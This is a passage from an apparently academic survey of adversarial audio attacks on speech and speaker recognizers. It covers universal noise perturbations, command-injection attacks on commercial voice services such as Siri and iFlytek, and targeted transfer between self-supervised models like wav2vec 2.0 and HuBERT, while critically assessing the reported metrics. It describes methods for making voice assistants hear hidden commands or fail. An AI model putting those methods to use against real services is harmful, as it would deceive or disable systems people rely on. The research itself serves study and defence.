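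Comparing peaks also understates how loud the perturbation is. Speech often averages 15 to 20 dB below its own peak, so a peak difference of 30 dB could mean an SNR of only about 10 to 15 dB, well below the 20 dB that Olivier and Raj treat as harmless to comprehension. Neekhara and colleagues call the perturbation "quasi-imperceptible", but that seems too generous a description of the loudest setting.

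They don't report WaveNet's accuracy on clean speech, which also matters. A less stable recognizer would change its transcript more in response to any disturbance, which would look like transfer under this success rule.

*Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) found something similar for audio classifiers, which give a recording a single label. Its perturbations worked on other models to some extent, mainly in untargeted attacks.

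### Do decision boundaries share directions?

To explain why one fixed sound can work on thousands of different sentences, Neekhara and colleagues adopt a geometric explanation from work on images. In this explanation, each recording is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the recording. Around that point is a region where the recognizer's transcript stays the same, and the shortest way out is straight towards the nearest boundary.

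Let g be the unit vector in the direction of that quickest way out, and d the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is roughly flat nearby, a perturbation δ crosses it when δ · g > d, so only the part of δ that points along g helps. For random noise in N dimensions, that part is typically about 1/√N of the noise's total length. The nine-second perturbation has 150,000 numbers, so random noise would need to be almost 400 times as long as a perturbation pointing straight along g to cross the boundary.

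Suppose the quickest way out for each sentence, g, leans slightly towards one common direction, so that a push in that direction has a tenth of its length along each g. One fixed push then needs to be only ten times as long as the ideal one, which makes it about 39 times shorter than the random noise, or 32 dB quieter. Even a weak tendency to share directions would therefore make a universal perturbation far more efficient than noise.

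The DeepSpeech results fit this account. A perturbation trained on some sentences works on new ones, and random noise with the same peak amplitude does much worse. But that experiment did not measure the directions, and the account would need to hold for many boundaries at once to explain a CER above 0.5.

It also describes the boundaries of a single recognizer. For the perturbation to transfer, a second recognizer must have similarly oriented boundaries, and the WaveNet results suggest at most a partial match. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023) argues that the boundaries of speech recognizers are irregular and unstable, unlike the smoother ones of image classifiers. If so, a direction that works on one recognizer would often fail on another.

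Later attackers have tried not to depend on this match by putting features of real speech into the perturbation. Any good recognizer must respond to the sounds of a phrase such as "open the door", whatever its decision boundaries look like. Several of the attacks below therefore train the perturbation toward a target text, even though the attacker only wants a wrong transcript.

### Noise against commercial services

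In *AdvDDoS*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took this approach to make services unusable (a denial-of-service attack) when they couldn't inspect the services' models. Their method starts with the features of a target phrase and works backwards to a sound that produces them, using a common feature extractor (MFCCs) and a local recognizer. Many different sounds can have nearly the same MFCCs.

They tested six commercial systems: the Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu speech services and the Siri, iFlytek and Google assistants. On Tencent's service, the attack produced a word error rate of 83% and a success rate of 53%. That success rate was at most 12 percentage points higher than that of ordinary universal perturbations.

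*DUAP* (2026) later compared this attack with a new one that tries to disrupt the transcript and impersonate a chosen speaker with a single noise. The comparison also included a targeted universal attack on DeepSpeech by Zong and colleagues (2021) and two attacks designed only for speaker recognition, one by Hanina and colleagues and one by Xie and colleagues. Sun, Jin and colleagues, who wrote *DUAP*, computed their perturbation on the small version of Whisper, using 500 LibriSpeech clips, and tested it on 150 others. They counted an attack as successful if the CER was at least 50%.

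| Attack | SNR | DeepSpeech 2 | Tencent | Alibaba | iFlytek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanina (speaker recognition) | 21.7 dB | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Xie (speaker recognition) | 11.9 dB | 6% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| DUAP | −7.0 dB | 100% | 84% | 84% | 60% |
| AdvDDoS | −10.2 dB | 100% | 18% | 54% | 37% |
| Zong | −21.8 dB | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A negative SNR means that the perturbation is louder than the speech. At −7 dB it has five times the power of the speech, and at −21.8 dB about 150 times. The Zong attack's perfect score is therefore almost no evidence of transfer, because any recognizer will fail if the speech is drowned out.

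DUAP is 3 dB quieter than AdvDDoS but does more damage to all three services, and on Tencent it succeeds more than four times as often. Loudness alone can't explain that, so how the noise is designed must matter on recognizers other than the proxy. How much it matters is unclear, because Sun, Jin and colleagues did not test random noise at −7 dB. The nearest substitute is a version of their perturbation trained only to mislead speaker recognition. It had an SNR of 3.3 dB and still succeeded on an average of 24% of the recordings across five recognizers.

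The DUAP paper describes the method's perceptual quality as high, but an automatic quality model gave it 1.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. DUAP includes a penalty meant to hide the noise beneath the speech, but the penalty made practically no difference. Without it, the SNR was −7.04 dB instead of −6.96 dB, and the quality score was 1.625.

Another recent attack is designed with newer recognizers in mind. *Universal Adversarial Example Generation Method with High Transferability* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a noise to change the features in a proxy Transformer's middle layers as much as possible, assuming that other Transformers process speech similarly there. It reports an average WER of 80.6% across several victims on LibriSpeech, well above earlier universal attacks. That figure can't be compared with the ones above without the loudness and a noise baseline. Other universal attacks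 rely on a closer relationship between the models. Examples are a short sound that silences Whisper and a perturbation that works on audio-language models with a shared encoder.

### Can one noise carry a command?

A targeted universal perturbation is harder to create, since it must make the recognizer output the same chosen text whatever the speaker says. *CommanderUAP* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier attempts, which show that even the proxy model can be hard to fool this way. Zong and colleagues achieved a success rate of about 99% on DeepSpeech for five commands when they let the perturbation be as loud as necessary, but 54% when they made it quieter. In 2021, Lu and colleagues attacked three types of recognizer without limiting loudness, and succeeded more than 99% of the time on one, about 40% on another and almost never on the third.

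CommanderUAP uses Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit, as its proxy. Kaldi assigns each frame a label for part of a speech sound, then assembles the labels into words. The attacker synthesises a spoken command, gets Kaldi's labels for it, and adjusts the perturbation until speech with the perturbation added gets the same labels.

The standard version has two layers. The first makes ordinary speech look like background noise to Kaldi, and the second adds the command. Across ten commands, this version worked on 64.6% of the test clips at an SNR of about 0 dB, meaning the perturbation was about as powerful as the speech. However, it transferred poorly, which Sun, Zhao and colleagues attribute to overfitting to Kaldi and to their limits on how noticeable the perturbation could be.

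To improve transfer, they dropped the first layer and repeated the command two or three times to fill the clip. They also relaxed the penalty on audible frequencies and set a random 30% of the perturbation's values to zero at each training step, to keep it from depending on any one detail. They tested five commands on four commercial services and counted an attempt as successful if the transcript contained the command at least once. The SNR was between 0 and 1 dB.

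| Recognizer | Average success | Range across commands |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi (proxy) | 31.4% | 25–36% |
| iFlytek | 66.6% | 50–79% |
| Baidu | 48.6% | 34–70% |
| Alibaba | 24.6% | 4–71% |
| Tencent | 13.2% | 0–59% |

Two of the services output the command more often than the proxy did. Sun, Zhao and colleagues suspect that iFlytek's model is related to Kaldi, but that could at best explain why iFlytek does as badly as Kaldi, not why it does worse.

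A simpler possibility is that the services were recognizing a voice that was really there, which a better recognizer would do more often. The paper reports elsewhere that people can clearly hear the command when a perturbation is built directly from it without the first layer, and the transferable version was built the same way. This method resembles the attack by Fang and colleagues, which starts from a synthetic voice, except that Fang's team hid the voice in a song with an SNR of about 22 dB.

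The results also depend heavily on the command. "Take a picture" worked on 71% of clips with Alibaba and 4% with Tencent, while "turn on the light" worked on 5% with Alibaba and 59% with Tencent. An attacker who can't test the target recognizer in advance would have little idea which command to use.

The paper's listening study tested only the two-layer version, so it doesn't show how audible the transferable version is. Its 50 participants noticed something added to the speech in every case. They mostly described it as electrical noise, and only 1.2% of the answers mentioned another voice. Nearly half said they would not accept a conversation with that much interference.

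### A fixed change inside a speech synthesizer

Adding noise to a waveform makes it sound worse even when the noise is well designed. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, wanted to protect phone and internet calls from automated surveillance without making them unpleasant to listen to. Their system, AudioShield, doesn't add a fixed sound at all. It uses VITS, a speech-synthesis model with an encoder that compresses speech into a code and a decoder that turns the code back into sound. AudioShield adds the same perturbation to every code:

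x′ = D(E(x) + δ)

where E is the encoder, D the decoder and x′ the protected recording. The change to the code is always the same, but the resulting change to the sound depends on what the speaker says. This makes AudioShield universal in the practical sense that it needs no new optimisation for each recording, but not in the original sense of one noise for all speech.

Jin and colleagues used DeepSpeech 2 as the proxy and trained on 500 LibriSpeech clips. They first synthesized several readings of a target phrase, such as "open the door", and scaled down each reading's code as far as they could while DeepSpeech 2 still recognized the phrase. They then chose the scaled-down reading with the lowest loss against the phrase and used its code as the starting point for the perturbation δ. During training they kept δ similar to that code, because they expected other recognizers to respond to the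 same speech features.

They tested the result on 2,000 short clips from VCTK, a collection of read English sentences, and counted a recording as protected if the character error rate was at least 50%. For comparison, they trained three older universal attacks, including the one by Neekhara and colleagues. The recognizers they attacked included Whisper-large-v3 and two built on large language models, Qwen-Audio and MooER. The last row gives predicted sound quality on a scale from 1 to 5, on which clean speech scored about 4.

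| Victim | Neekhara | Zong | AdvDDoS | AudioShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 63% | 31% | 91% |
| Amazon | 32% | 50% | 19% | 78% |
| iFlytek | 75% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Alibaba | 58% | 51% | 64% | 81% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 24% | 66% | 36% | 85% |
| Qwen-Audio | 45% | 70% | 45% | 77% |
| MooER | 39% | 64% | 48% | 80% |
| Sound quality | 1.71 | 1.33 | 1.54 | 2.45 |

AudioShield has the highest success rate on every recognizer tested and the best sound quality. Its success rate also varies little between recognizers, unlike those of the older attacks. The Neekhara perturbation, for instance, succeeds three times as often on iFlytek as on Whisper-large-v3, so testing an attack on a single recognizer can be misleading.

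AudioShield's advantage over AdvDDoS is smaller than it appears in this table, because all the targeted methods in it used the phrase "open the door". Jin and colleagues tried ten phrases on iFlytek, and this one gave AdvDDoS its worst result and AudioShield one of its best. Averaged over all ten, AudioShield protected 71% of recordings and AdvDDoS 61%. With "take a picture", AdvDDoS did better, protecting 81% to AudioShield's 56%.

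Jin and colleagues left out recordings for which a service returned nothing or a model repeated a short string many times. This avoids counting a failure to transcribe noisy audio as a successful attack. It also means the percentages describe only the recordings that the victim system could process, and that set may differ between attacks.

The effect of the perturbation is also hard to separate from the effect of VITS. Passing speech through an encoder and decoder can blur some sounds, and an arbitrary change to the code can blur more. Fair baselines would be speech passed through VITS with no perturbation and speech with a random perturbation of the same size. The paper's main comparisons include neither. They do show that the direction of the perturbation matters, because without the term that keeps it close to the target phrase, the success rate on iFlytek and Alibaba was only about 55%.

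SNR is of little use here because the decoder rebuilds the whole waveform, so Jin and colleagues asked 49 people to rate the recordings. AudioShield averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 1.16 to 1.56 for the older attacks, which supports the claim that it sounds better than they do. But the participants rated quality and did not write down the words, so the study doesn't show that listeners can follow everything AudioShield produces. That is a serious omission for a tool meant to keep calls intelligible to people.

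The protection still worked after several kinds of processing. When Jin and colleagues reduced the sampling rate from 16,000 to 10,000 samples a second and then restored it, which removes high frequencies, the success rate on the four commercial services stayed between 82% and 91%. They also played ten recordings through a laptop speaker to voice assistants half a metre away, and counted the best of three attempts. Siri got eight wrong, Google Assistant five and Alexa three. A live version added about 0.4 seconds of delay, which would be noticeable in conversation.

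### Universal noise in speaker recognition

In the clearest test across two very different speaker recognition models, a universal perturbation failed to transfer. This is surprising because these models give one answer for a whole recording, which should make them easier targets than speech recognizers, by the reasoning about output formats above. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, took a ready-made perturbation computed on SincNet, which learns its filters from the raw waveform. They applied it to x-vector systems, which compute frequency features first and then summarise the voice as a single vector.

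The task was to identify which of 40 speakers had made each of 1,283 recordings. With the universal perturbation, five x-vector systems and a combination of three of them were still right at least 99.9% of the time, even when the perturbation's peak could reach 0.3 on a scale where 1 is the loudest possible sound. A gradient attack made directly on each of the five systems reduced accuracy to almost zero with a peak of only 0.01. Joshi and colleagues conclude that attacks do not transfer from a proxy that differs greatly from the victim.

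Their results call for caution because the systems they had retrained to resist attacks were often more accurate with the universal perturbation than on clean speech. One scored 85% with it and 71% without it. This is hard to explain if both figures come from the same recordings and the perturbation reached its permitted peak.

Later work has had more success. *Transferable universal adversarial perturbations against speaker recognition systems* (2024) reports that concentrating on the features that matter most for recognizing a voice produced some transfer across models and datasets. Sun, Jin and colleagues went further with DUAP, whose perturbation must make every speaker sound like one chosen person. They trained it on three speaker models at once and rescaled each model's loss so that none dominated.

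Three further models each identified at least 99.9% of 800 recordings as the chosen speaker out of 81 candidates. The two older speaker attacks tested, by Hanina and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, succeeded 99% and 73% of the time on one model, but never more than 33% of the time on any of the other five.

Training on three models probably helped, but DUAP's perturbation was also 19 to 29 dB louder than the other two, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training helped. Speaker models seem to take less noise to fool than speech recognizers. When Sun, Jin and colleagues trained the perturbation only to impersonate the speaker, it was about 10 dB quieter than the full version and still succeeded 82% of the time.

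The choice of models may also have helped, since WavLM, one of the three proxies, and HuBERT, one of the victims, both start with self-supervised pretraining. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the attack worked just as well on an x-vector system and an older statistical model that has no such pretraining.

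## How well do targeted attacks transfer between self-supervised speech models?

The universal noises above had to be about as loud as the speech to transfer a command to a second recognizer. Olivier and colleagues found that much quieter targeted perturbations, at an average SNR of 30 dB, transfer between recognizers in one group. These recognizers differ from others in their self-supervised pretraining, in which they learn to predict hidden parts of unlabelled recordings. The best-known members are wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec, all from Facebook AI (now Meta), and Microsoft's WavLM.

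### How the models learn from unlabelled speech

Pretraining is attractive because transcripts are expensive. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note that speech recognizers at the time needed thousands of hours of transcribed speech, which hardly any of the world's nearly 7,000 languages have. They pretrained a model on 53,200 hours of audiobooks, then fine-tuned it on ten minutes of transcribed speech. Combined with a separate language model, it reached a WER of 4.8% on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings.

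In wav2vec 2.0, seven convolutional layers turn the waveform into a series of vectors, one about every 20 milliseconds, and a Transformer relates these vectors to one another. During pretraining, the software picks 6.5% of the vectors at random and hides a run of ten starting from each. The runs overlap, so this hides about 49% of the recording.

The model then has to work out what was there. A separate module, which receives the vectors before any are hidden, replaces each one with an entry from a learned inventory of up to 102,400 sound units. At each hidden position t, the Transformer outputs a vector c_t. Training rewards this vector for being closer to the true unit, q_t, than to 100 wrong units from other hidden parts of the same recording:

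loss = −log [ exp(sim(c_t, q_t)/0.1) / Σ exp(sim(c_t, q)/0.1) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the true unit and the 100 wrong ones. The loss is log 101, or about 4.6, when the model assigns all 101 units equal probability, and it approaches zero as the probability of the true unit approaches 1.

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) kept this architecture but changed the task. The researchers first sort short frames of audio into clusters of similar sounds, and the model predicts the cluster number of each hidden frame. The first set of 100 clusters comes from MFCCs. After one round of training, the model's internal features describe speech better than MFCCs do, so the researchers sort these features into 500 clusters and train again on the new labels. The two bigger versions, Large and X-Large, learned to predict the same labels, taken from the smaller Base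 version, on the same 60,000 hours of audiobooks.

Data2vec trains one copy of the network, the student, to reproduce the internal vectors of another copy, the teacher, without using an inventory of sounds. The teacher receives the whole recording, while the student receives it with parts hidden. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. WavLM predicts cluster labels as HuBERT does, but some of its training recordings have noise or a second voice mixed in, and it must still predict the labels of the original speech.

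The models differ more in their training tasks than in their architectures. The Base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT both have 12 Transformer blocks and about 95 million parameters, and the Large versions have 24 blocks and about 317 million. HuBERT X-Large has 48 blocks and 964 million parameters, but its convolutional layers have the same dimensions as those of the smaller models. Data2vec and WavLM have nearly the same architecture.

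None of these models outputs text after pretraining. To make a recognizer, developers add a layer that outputs a probability for each letter in every frame, and train on transcribed speech. The usual loss is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which adds up the probabilities of all the frame-by-frame spellings that collapse to the correct transcript. Baevski et al. and Hsu et al. both leave the convolutional layers unchanged during this training, so two recognizers fine-tuned this way from the same pretrained model process the waveform identically in their first seven layers.

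### An early hint in wav2vec 2.0

Olivier and Raj came across the effect while comparing attacks on many recognizers, three of which were wav2vec 2.0 models. Two were fine-tuned from the same pretrained Base model, one on 960 hours of transcribed speech and the other on 100 hours, and the third was a Large model. For the targeted test, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. For each one, they chose from three target sentences the one closest in length to the real transcript. For the untargeted test, they used projected gradient descent at an SNR of 25 dB.

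| Proxy | Victim | Untargeted: WER against the true text | Targeted: WER against the target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 960 hours | Base, 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
| Base, 100 hours | Base, 960 hours | 84% | 61% |
| Large | Base, 960 hours | 37% | 63% |
| Base, 960 hours | Large | 46% | 91% |

A low figure in the last column means a strong attack. Between recognizers without self-supervised pretraining, that figure had never dropped below 86%.

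Transfer between the two Base models is less surprising, since they began with identical parameters. Transfer from Large to Base is more informative because the models differ in size and starting parameters, yet the Base model still output much of the target text. The targeted attack from Base to Large failed almost completely.

Olivier and Raj also attacked the pretrained Base model before any fine-tuning. Because there was no transcript to target, they looked for the perturbation δ that moved the model's internal representation c(x) furthest, maximising ‖c(x + δ) − c(x)‖². At 30 dB, these perturbations raised the WER of the 960-hour recognizer from 4% to 49% and that of the 100-hour recognizer from 6% to 29%. The Large model's WER rose from 2.9% to 3.4%. Even at 20 dB it reached only 10%, while two unrelated recurrent recognizers reached 23%. This attack seems to have exploited the Base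 model's particular parameters, so it can't explain why targeted perturbations also transferred from Large to Base.

### The main experiment

Olivier and Raj then joined Abdullah, whose team had found no targeted transfer between copies of DeepSpeech, for a larger test designed to give transfer a good chance. For each of 85 LibriSpeech recordings, Olivier and colleagues took a target text t from a list of 13 sentences and looked for the perturbation δ that minimised

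L(f₁(x + δ), t) + L(f₂(x + δ), t) + c‖δ‖²

while keeping every number in δ between −ε and ε. The proxies f₁ and f₂ were recognizers built on wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large, and L is the loss against the target text. Adding the two losses forces the perturbation to work on both proxies. A quirk of wav2vec 2.0 that HuBERT doesn't share is then of little use to the attacker. The optimisation ran for 10,000 steps, twice as many as in the earlier Carlini–Wagner test.

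The researchers used a third model, data2vec Base, to decide when to stop optimizing a perturbation. They checked its transcripts to judge whether the perturbation worked beyond the two proxies, but did not use its gradients. This is similar to using validation data to stop training before a model overfits. Because data2vec Base helped select the perturbations, its own errors can't count as transfer.

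The other twelve recognizers had no part in making the perturbations. Their results fall into clear groups.

| Victims | Number | Targeted score | Untargeted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, pretrained on similar data | 6 | about 50–81% | 100% |
| Self-supervised, pretrained on other data | 2 | about 20% | 100% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–7.5% | 63–91% |

With 85 recordings and scores between 0% and 100%, the margin of error on any one average is at most about 11 percentage points. The gaps between 50% and 20% and between 20% and 7.5% are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of a few points within a group may be. The margin could be somewhat wider because the 85 attacks shared 13 target sentences, some of which may be easier to produce than others.

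HuBERT X-Large, the victim most closely related to a proxy, had the highest targeted score. It learned the same labels from the same recordings as the proxy HuBERT Large but is three times the size, so the attack did not depend on the two networks matching layer for layer. The lower end of the range is a better guide to transfer between self-supervised models in general, because the highest score comes from such a closely related pair.

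"Similar data" here means English audiobooks read by volunteers for the LibriVox project. LibriSpeech comes from LibriVox, as do the larger collections that Facebook's researchers used to pretrain their Large models. The attacked recordings also come from LibriSpeech, so the experiment tested the attack on the kind of speech that the proxies and the six most vulnerable victims were trained on. The result might be different for phone calls or accented conversation.

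One of the two victims in the "other data" group is a WavLM model pretrained on the LibriVox recordings used for HuBERT, along with speech from other sources. So the attack success rate can be only about 20% even when the victim learned from the same audiobooks as the proxies. With only two models in the group, we can't tell whether the added data, the different pretraining task or something else explains the low rate.

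Even for the four conventional recognizers, the untargeted scores show far more damage than Olivier and Raj's earlier test, although the new perturbations were 5 dB quieter. In that test, untargeted perturbations at 25 dB raised the WER to only 14% and 34% between conventional recognizers with separate encoders. The new perturbations were optimised on two proxies for 10,000 steps, compared with one proxy and 100 steps in the earlier test, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

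Ordinary noise can't explain the scores of 100%. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, three seconds of white noise at 20 dB, ten times the power of these perturbations, changed the WER of a wav2vec 2.0 Large recognizer by no more than 0.2 points. The four conventional recognizers may be more sensitive to noise, so they would need the same test before their scores of 63% to 91% could be interpreted fairly.

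### What does a score of 81% mean?

The targeted score gives credit for partly correct sentences, so a score of 81% doesn't mean that 81% of the attacks produced the whole target text. If each word had an independent 81% chance of being correct, a ten-word target would appear in full about 12% of the time. With a 50% chance per word, it would appear in full about once in a thousand attempts. Speech recognition errors usually cluster, which leaves more sentences error-free, so the true share of complete successes is probably higher than these estimates. It can't be much above 81% for HuBERT X-Large or 50% for the least affected of the six.

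*Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* was presented at a workshop on adversarial machine learning in 2023. Its abstract reports targeted transfer "with up to 80% accuracy", which a reader could easily mistake for the share of attacks that succeeded. The difference between accuracy and success rate matters more to an attacker who wants a voice assistant to carry out an exact command than to one who wants a transcript to contain most of a false statement.

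The scores also depend on how the victim turns letter probabilities into words. Many recognizers do this with the help of a separate language model, which favours likely sequences of words. Without one, the six most vulnerable victims scored 39.5% to 63.9%, well below the 50% to 81% in the main results. A CTC recognizer spells words out letter by letter, so an imperfect attack may produce something like "opn the dor". The language model corrects this to "open the door", just as it corrects the recognizer's mistakes on ordinary speech.

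Olivier's public dataset, *librispeech_asr_adversarial*, holds the 85 original clips and three altered versions of each. One version limits the perturbation's peak to 0.015, on a scale where 1 is the loudest possible sound, and another allows 0.04, which is 8.5 dB louder. A wav2vec 2.0 Base recognizer fine-tuned on 960 hours, without a language model, has a WER against the target text of 58% on the quieter version and 50% on the louder one, which correspond to targeted scores of 42% and 50%. Nearly tripling the amplitude raised the targeted score by less than nine points, so loudness is not the main limit on the attack against this recognizer.

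### Are the lowest scores chance word matches?

The four recognizers without self-supervised pretraining scored 6% to 7.5%. These scores could reflect a small amount of targeted transfer or none, because English sentences share many words by chance.

An attack can score above 0% even when the perturbation has no effect on the recognizer. For example, the recognizer might correctly output "he walked to the river in the morning" when the target text is "she wanted to see the city in winter". The words "to", "the" and "in" appear in the same order in both, so it takes only six edits to turn the output into the eight-word target. This gives a WER of 75% and an attack score of 25%. Most pairs of sentences would match less well, but a few such pairs are enough to raise an average over 85 recordings to several per cent.

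When Olivier and colleagues made the perturbation louder by lowering the SNR to 22 dB, the scores of the four conventional recognizers fell to between 1.2% and 3.5%. If the attack were transferring even a little of the target text, a louder perturbation should have raised the scores, as it did for the wav2vec 2.0 Base recognizer. A fall would be expected if the matches were due to chance, because a louder perturbation ruins more of the true transcript, including the common words that happened to agree with the target.

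So the 6% to 7.5% is probably all, or nearly all, due to chance. Scoring each victim's transcripts of the unaltered recordings against the same targets would show whether this is true, and would take almost no effort.

Chance probably doesn't explain the 20% on the two self-supervised models with other pretraining data. They scored about three times as high as the conventional recognizers on the same recordings and targets, even though their transcripts contained more errors, which should have left fewer accidental matches. Some of the target text seems to have transferred to these two models, but roughly one word in five would rarely amount to a usable command.

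### Later tests leave the targeted result unrepeated

Independent replications of the targeted experiment are hard to find, as are scores for the released recordings on recognizers that came out after 2022. Several later papers use the same family of models but measure something else.

The closest study is *Hearing the Unspoken*, which tests untargeted transfer between recognizers built on wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large, the same two pretrained models that Olivier and colleagues used as proxies. The attack is meant for live speech. A language model predicts what the speaker will say next from the first few seconds, and a neural network generates a perturbation for a three-second stretch that follows. The figures below are WERs at 20 dB, compared with about 2% on clean speech.

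| Speech heard before the attack | Made on wav2vec 2.0, tested on wav2vec 2.0 | Made on wav2vec 2.0, tested on HuBERT | Made on HuBERT, tested on HuBERT | Made on HuBERT, tested on wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 36% | 19% | 21% | 12% |
| 2 seconds | 33% | 19% | 25% | 4% |
| 3 seconds | 23% | 12% | 15% | 7% |
| 4 seconds | 21% | 9% | 15% | 7% |

These results look far weaker than the untargeted scores of 100% in the 2022 experiment, but they don't contradict them. This attack disturbs only three seconds of each recording, so it has little effect on words outside that stretch, and the attacker must choose the perturbation before hearing the speech it will cover. Olivier and colleagues had the whole recording and 10,000 steps to refine each perturbation. The table supports transfer in both directions within the family and suggests that wav2vec 2.0 is the better proxy. Perturbations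 made on wav2vec 2.0 kept about a third to a half of their effect on HuBERT, while those made on HuBERT kept anywhere from less than a tenth to half of their effect on wav2vec 2.0.

Self-supervised models can also help an attack without being its proxy or its victim. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) computed targeted perturbations on DeepSpeech 2. They also optimized the attacked recording to resemble a real recording of the target sentence in the internal features of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM. WavLM's features helped most, and features from lower layers helped more than features from higher layers.

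With this addition, the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate rose from 29.5% to 60% on Whisper-large-v3 and from 26% to 62% on iFlytek's service. But the team counted an attack as successful whenever more than half the characters in the transcript differed from the speaker's real words. Although every perturbation had a target text, the reported scores don't measure how often any victim produced it. The SNR was also only about 9 dB, so the perturbations had more than a hundred times as much power relative to the speech as they would at 30 dB.

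Attacks made on other kinds of speech models seem to have little effect on self-supervised ones. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that most perturbations made on the small version of Whisper, which OpenAI trained on transcribed speech, transferred poorly to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT recognizers. The exception was an attack that changed the self-supervised features of the speech and then rebuilt the sound from them. That fits the idea that self-supervised models are vulnerable to the same attacks because they have features in common, though this test was also untargeted.

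The models are still fragile at 30 dB when the attacker has full access. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, chose that strength to match the 2022 experiment. They added simple classifiers to wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM and attacked each system directly. On spoken keyword recognition, the wav2vec 2.0 system's accuracy fell from 95% to 5.5%, and the other two did about as badly.

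Their defence trains the pretrained model to keep its internal features stable in every layer when an attacker alters the sound. Combined with an adjustment to the classifier, it raised the wav2vec 2.0 system's accuracy under attack to 67% and lowered its accuracy on clean speech by about three points. "Transferable" in the title means that the protection carries over to new tasks without further adversarial training. Mousavi and colleagues did not test whether the defence also stops a perturbation made on a different model, or whether it works for full transcription. *Speech Robust Bench*, which compares many recognizers under attack, also has no transfer figures because it computes perturbations separately for each recognizer.

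The evidence for targeted transfer therefore comes from one research group, 85 audiobook clips, 13 target sentences and a score that doesn't measure how many target sentences were transcribed exactly. The recordings are public, so anyone could run a current recognizer on them and count exact matches. The third altered version in the dataset adds simulated room echo to the quieter perturbation, but Olivier and colleagues give no results for it, so it remains unclear whether recognizers would still output the target text if the audio were played through a loudspeaker.

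## Why does self-supervised pretraining make attacks transfer?

The most vulnerable recognizers share more than self-supervised pretraining. They also have nearly the same architecture, take the raw waveform as input and output text letter by letter, and most were trained on the same audiobooks. To find out how much pretraining itself contributes, Olivier and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 recognizers with different amounts of it. They suspect that predicting hidden audio during pretraining leads separately trained models to rely on many of the same patterns in the sound, which they call feature overlap. Their comparisons make a good case that pretraining matters, but the evidence that feature overlap is the reason is much weaker.

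### Recognizers with and without pretraining

For these tests, the researchers made each perturbation with one proxy and 1,000 steps. This attack was much weaker than the one with two proxies and 10,000 steps, and it rarely produced whole target words on other models, so they scored it by character. No wav2vec 2.0 recognizer without pretraining was publicly available, so they trained a Base and a Large version from scratch on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of transcribed speech.

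| Victim | Proxy: Large, 960 hours of pretraining | Proxy: Large, 60,000 hours of pretraining | Proxy: Base, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, pretrained, 960 hours of transcribed speech | 47% | 45% | 3% |
| Base, pretrained, 10 hours of transcribed speech | 43% | 43% | 3% |
| Large, pretrained on 60,000 hours | 25% | – | 3% |
| Base, no pretraining | 11% | 7% | – |
| Large, no pretraining | 11% | 8% | 23% |

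The header of the paper's table puts the proxies in the columns, but the caption puts them in the rows. The header must be right, because only that reading gives the 2% to 3% the researchers report for unpretrained proxies and pretrained victims.

Those scores are so low, and so similar across victims, that the pretrained models were probably just transcribing what the speaker said. They are well below the 15% to 20% that two random sentences would score by chance, probably because a correct transcript often has many more letters than the target, and each extra letter counts as an error. The recordings lasted up to 14 seconds, while the longest target has 21 words. Since failed attacks can score this low, the 19% to 23% between the two unpretrained models may be weak but real transfer, although they scored zero on whole words in both directions.

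The unpretrained models have the same architecture as the pretrained ones and learned from the same transcripts, so neither can be enough to make attacks transfer. But the unpretrained models also recognized speech poorly. Their WER was 9.1% (Large) and 11.3% (Base), while Baevski and colleagues had reached 3.0% with a Large model trained from scratch. For a fairer comparison, Olivier and colleagues included a pretrained Base model that had seen only ten hours of transcribed speech and had a WER of 11.1%, almost the same as the unpretrained Base model's.

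This pair shows that, at equal accuracy, pretraining makes a recognizer much easier to attack but only slightly more useful for attacking others. Attacks from both Large proxies scored 43% against the pretrained model, compared with 11% and 7% against its unpretrained counterpart. Perturbations made with the pretrained model scored 13% and 6% on the two Large models, while those made with the unpretrained model scored 2% and 3%. Low accuracy doesn't explain why unpretrained models resist attack, because three of the four conventional recognizers in the main experiment had a WER between 2.3% and 3.5% and still produced almost none of the target text.

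Architecture may also matter. Nafez and colleagues say transfer between speech recognizers depends heavily on architecture, and *Hearing the Unspoken* attributes the transfer between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT partly to their shared waveform layers and their frame-by-frame prediction of letters. In that study, four kinds of untargeted perturbation made on those two models barely affected the small version of Whisper, raising its average WER from 4% by about half a percentage point or less. Whisper takes a spectrogram as input, generates text one token at a time using the preceding text as context, and had no self-supervised pretraining. Any of these differences could explain the weak transfer.

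### What makes a good proxy?

Olivier and colleagues also fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 Base on different amounts of transcribed speech and used each version as a proxy. All four victim models were trained on the full 960 hours. The scores are again calculated by character.

| Transcribed speech used for the proxy | wav2vec 2.0 Large (960 hours of pretraining) | wav2vec 2.0 Large (60,000 hours) | HuBERT Large | data2vec Large |
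|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960 hours | 45% | 29% | 24% | 29% |
| 100 hours | 20% | 11% | 7% | 9% |
| 10 hours | 13% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
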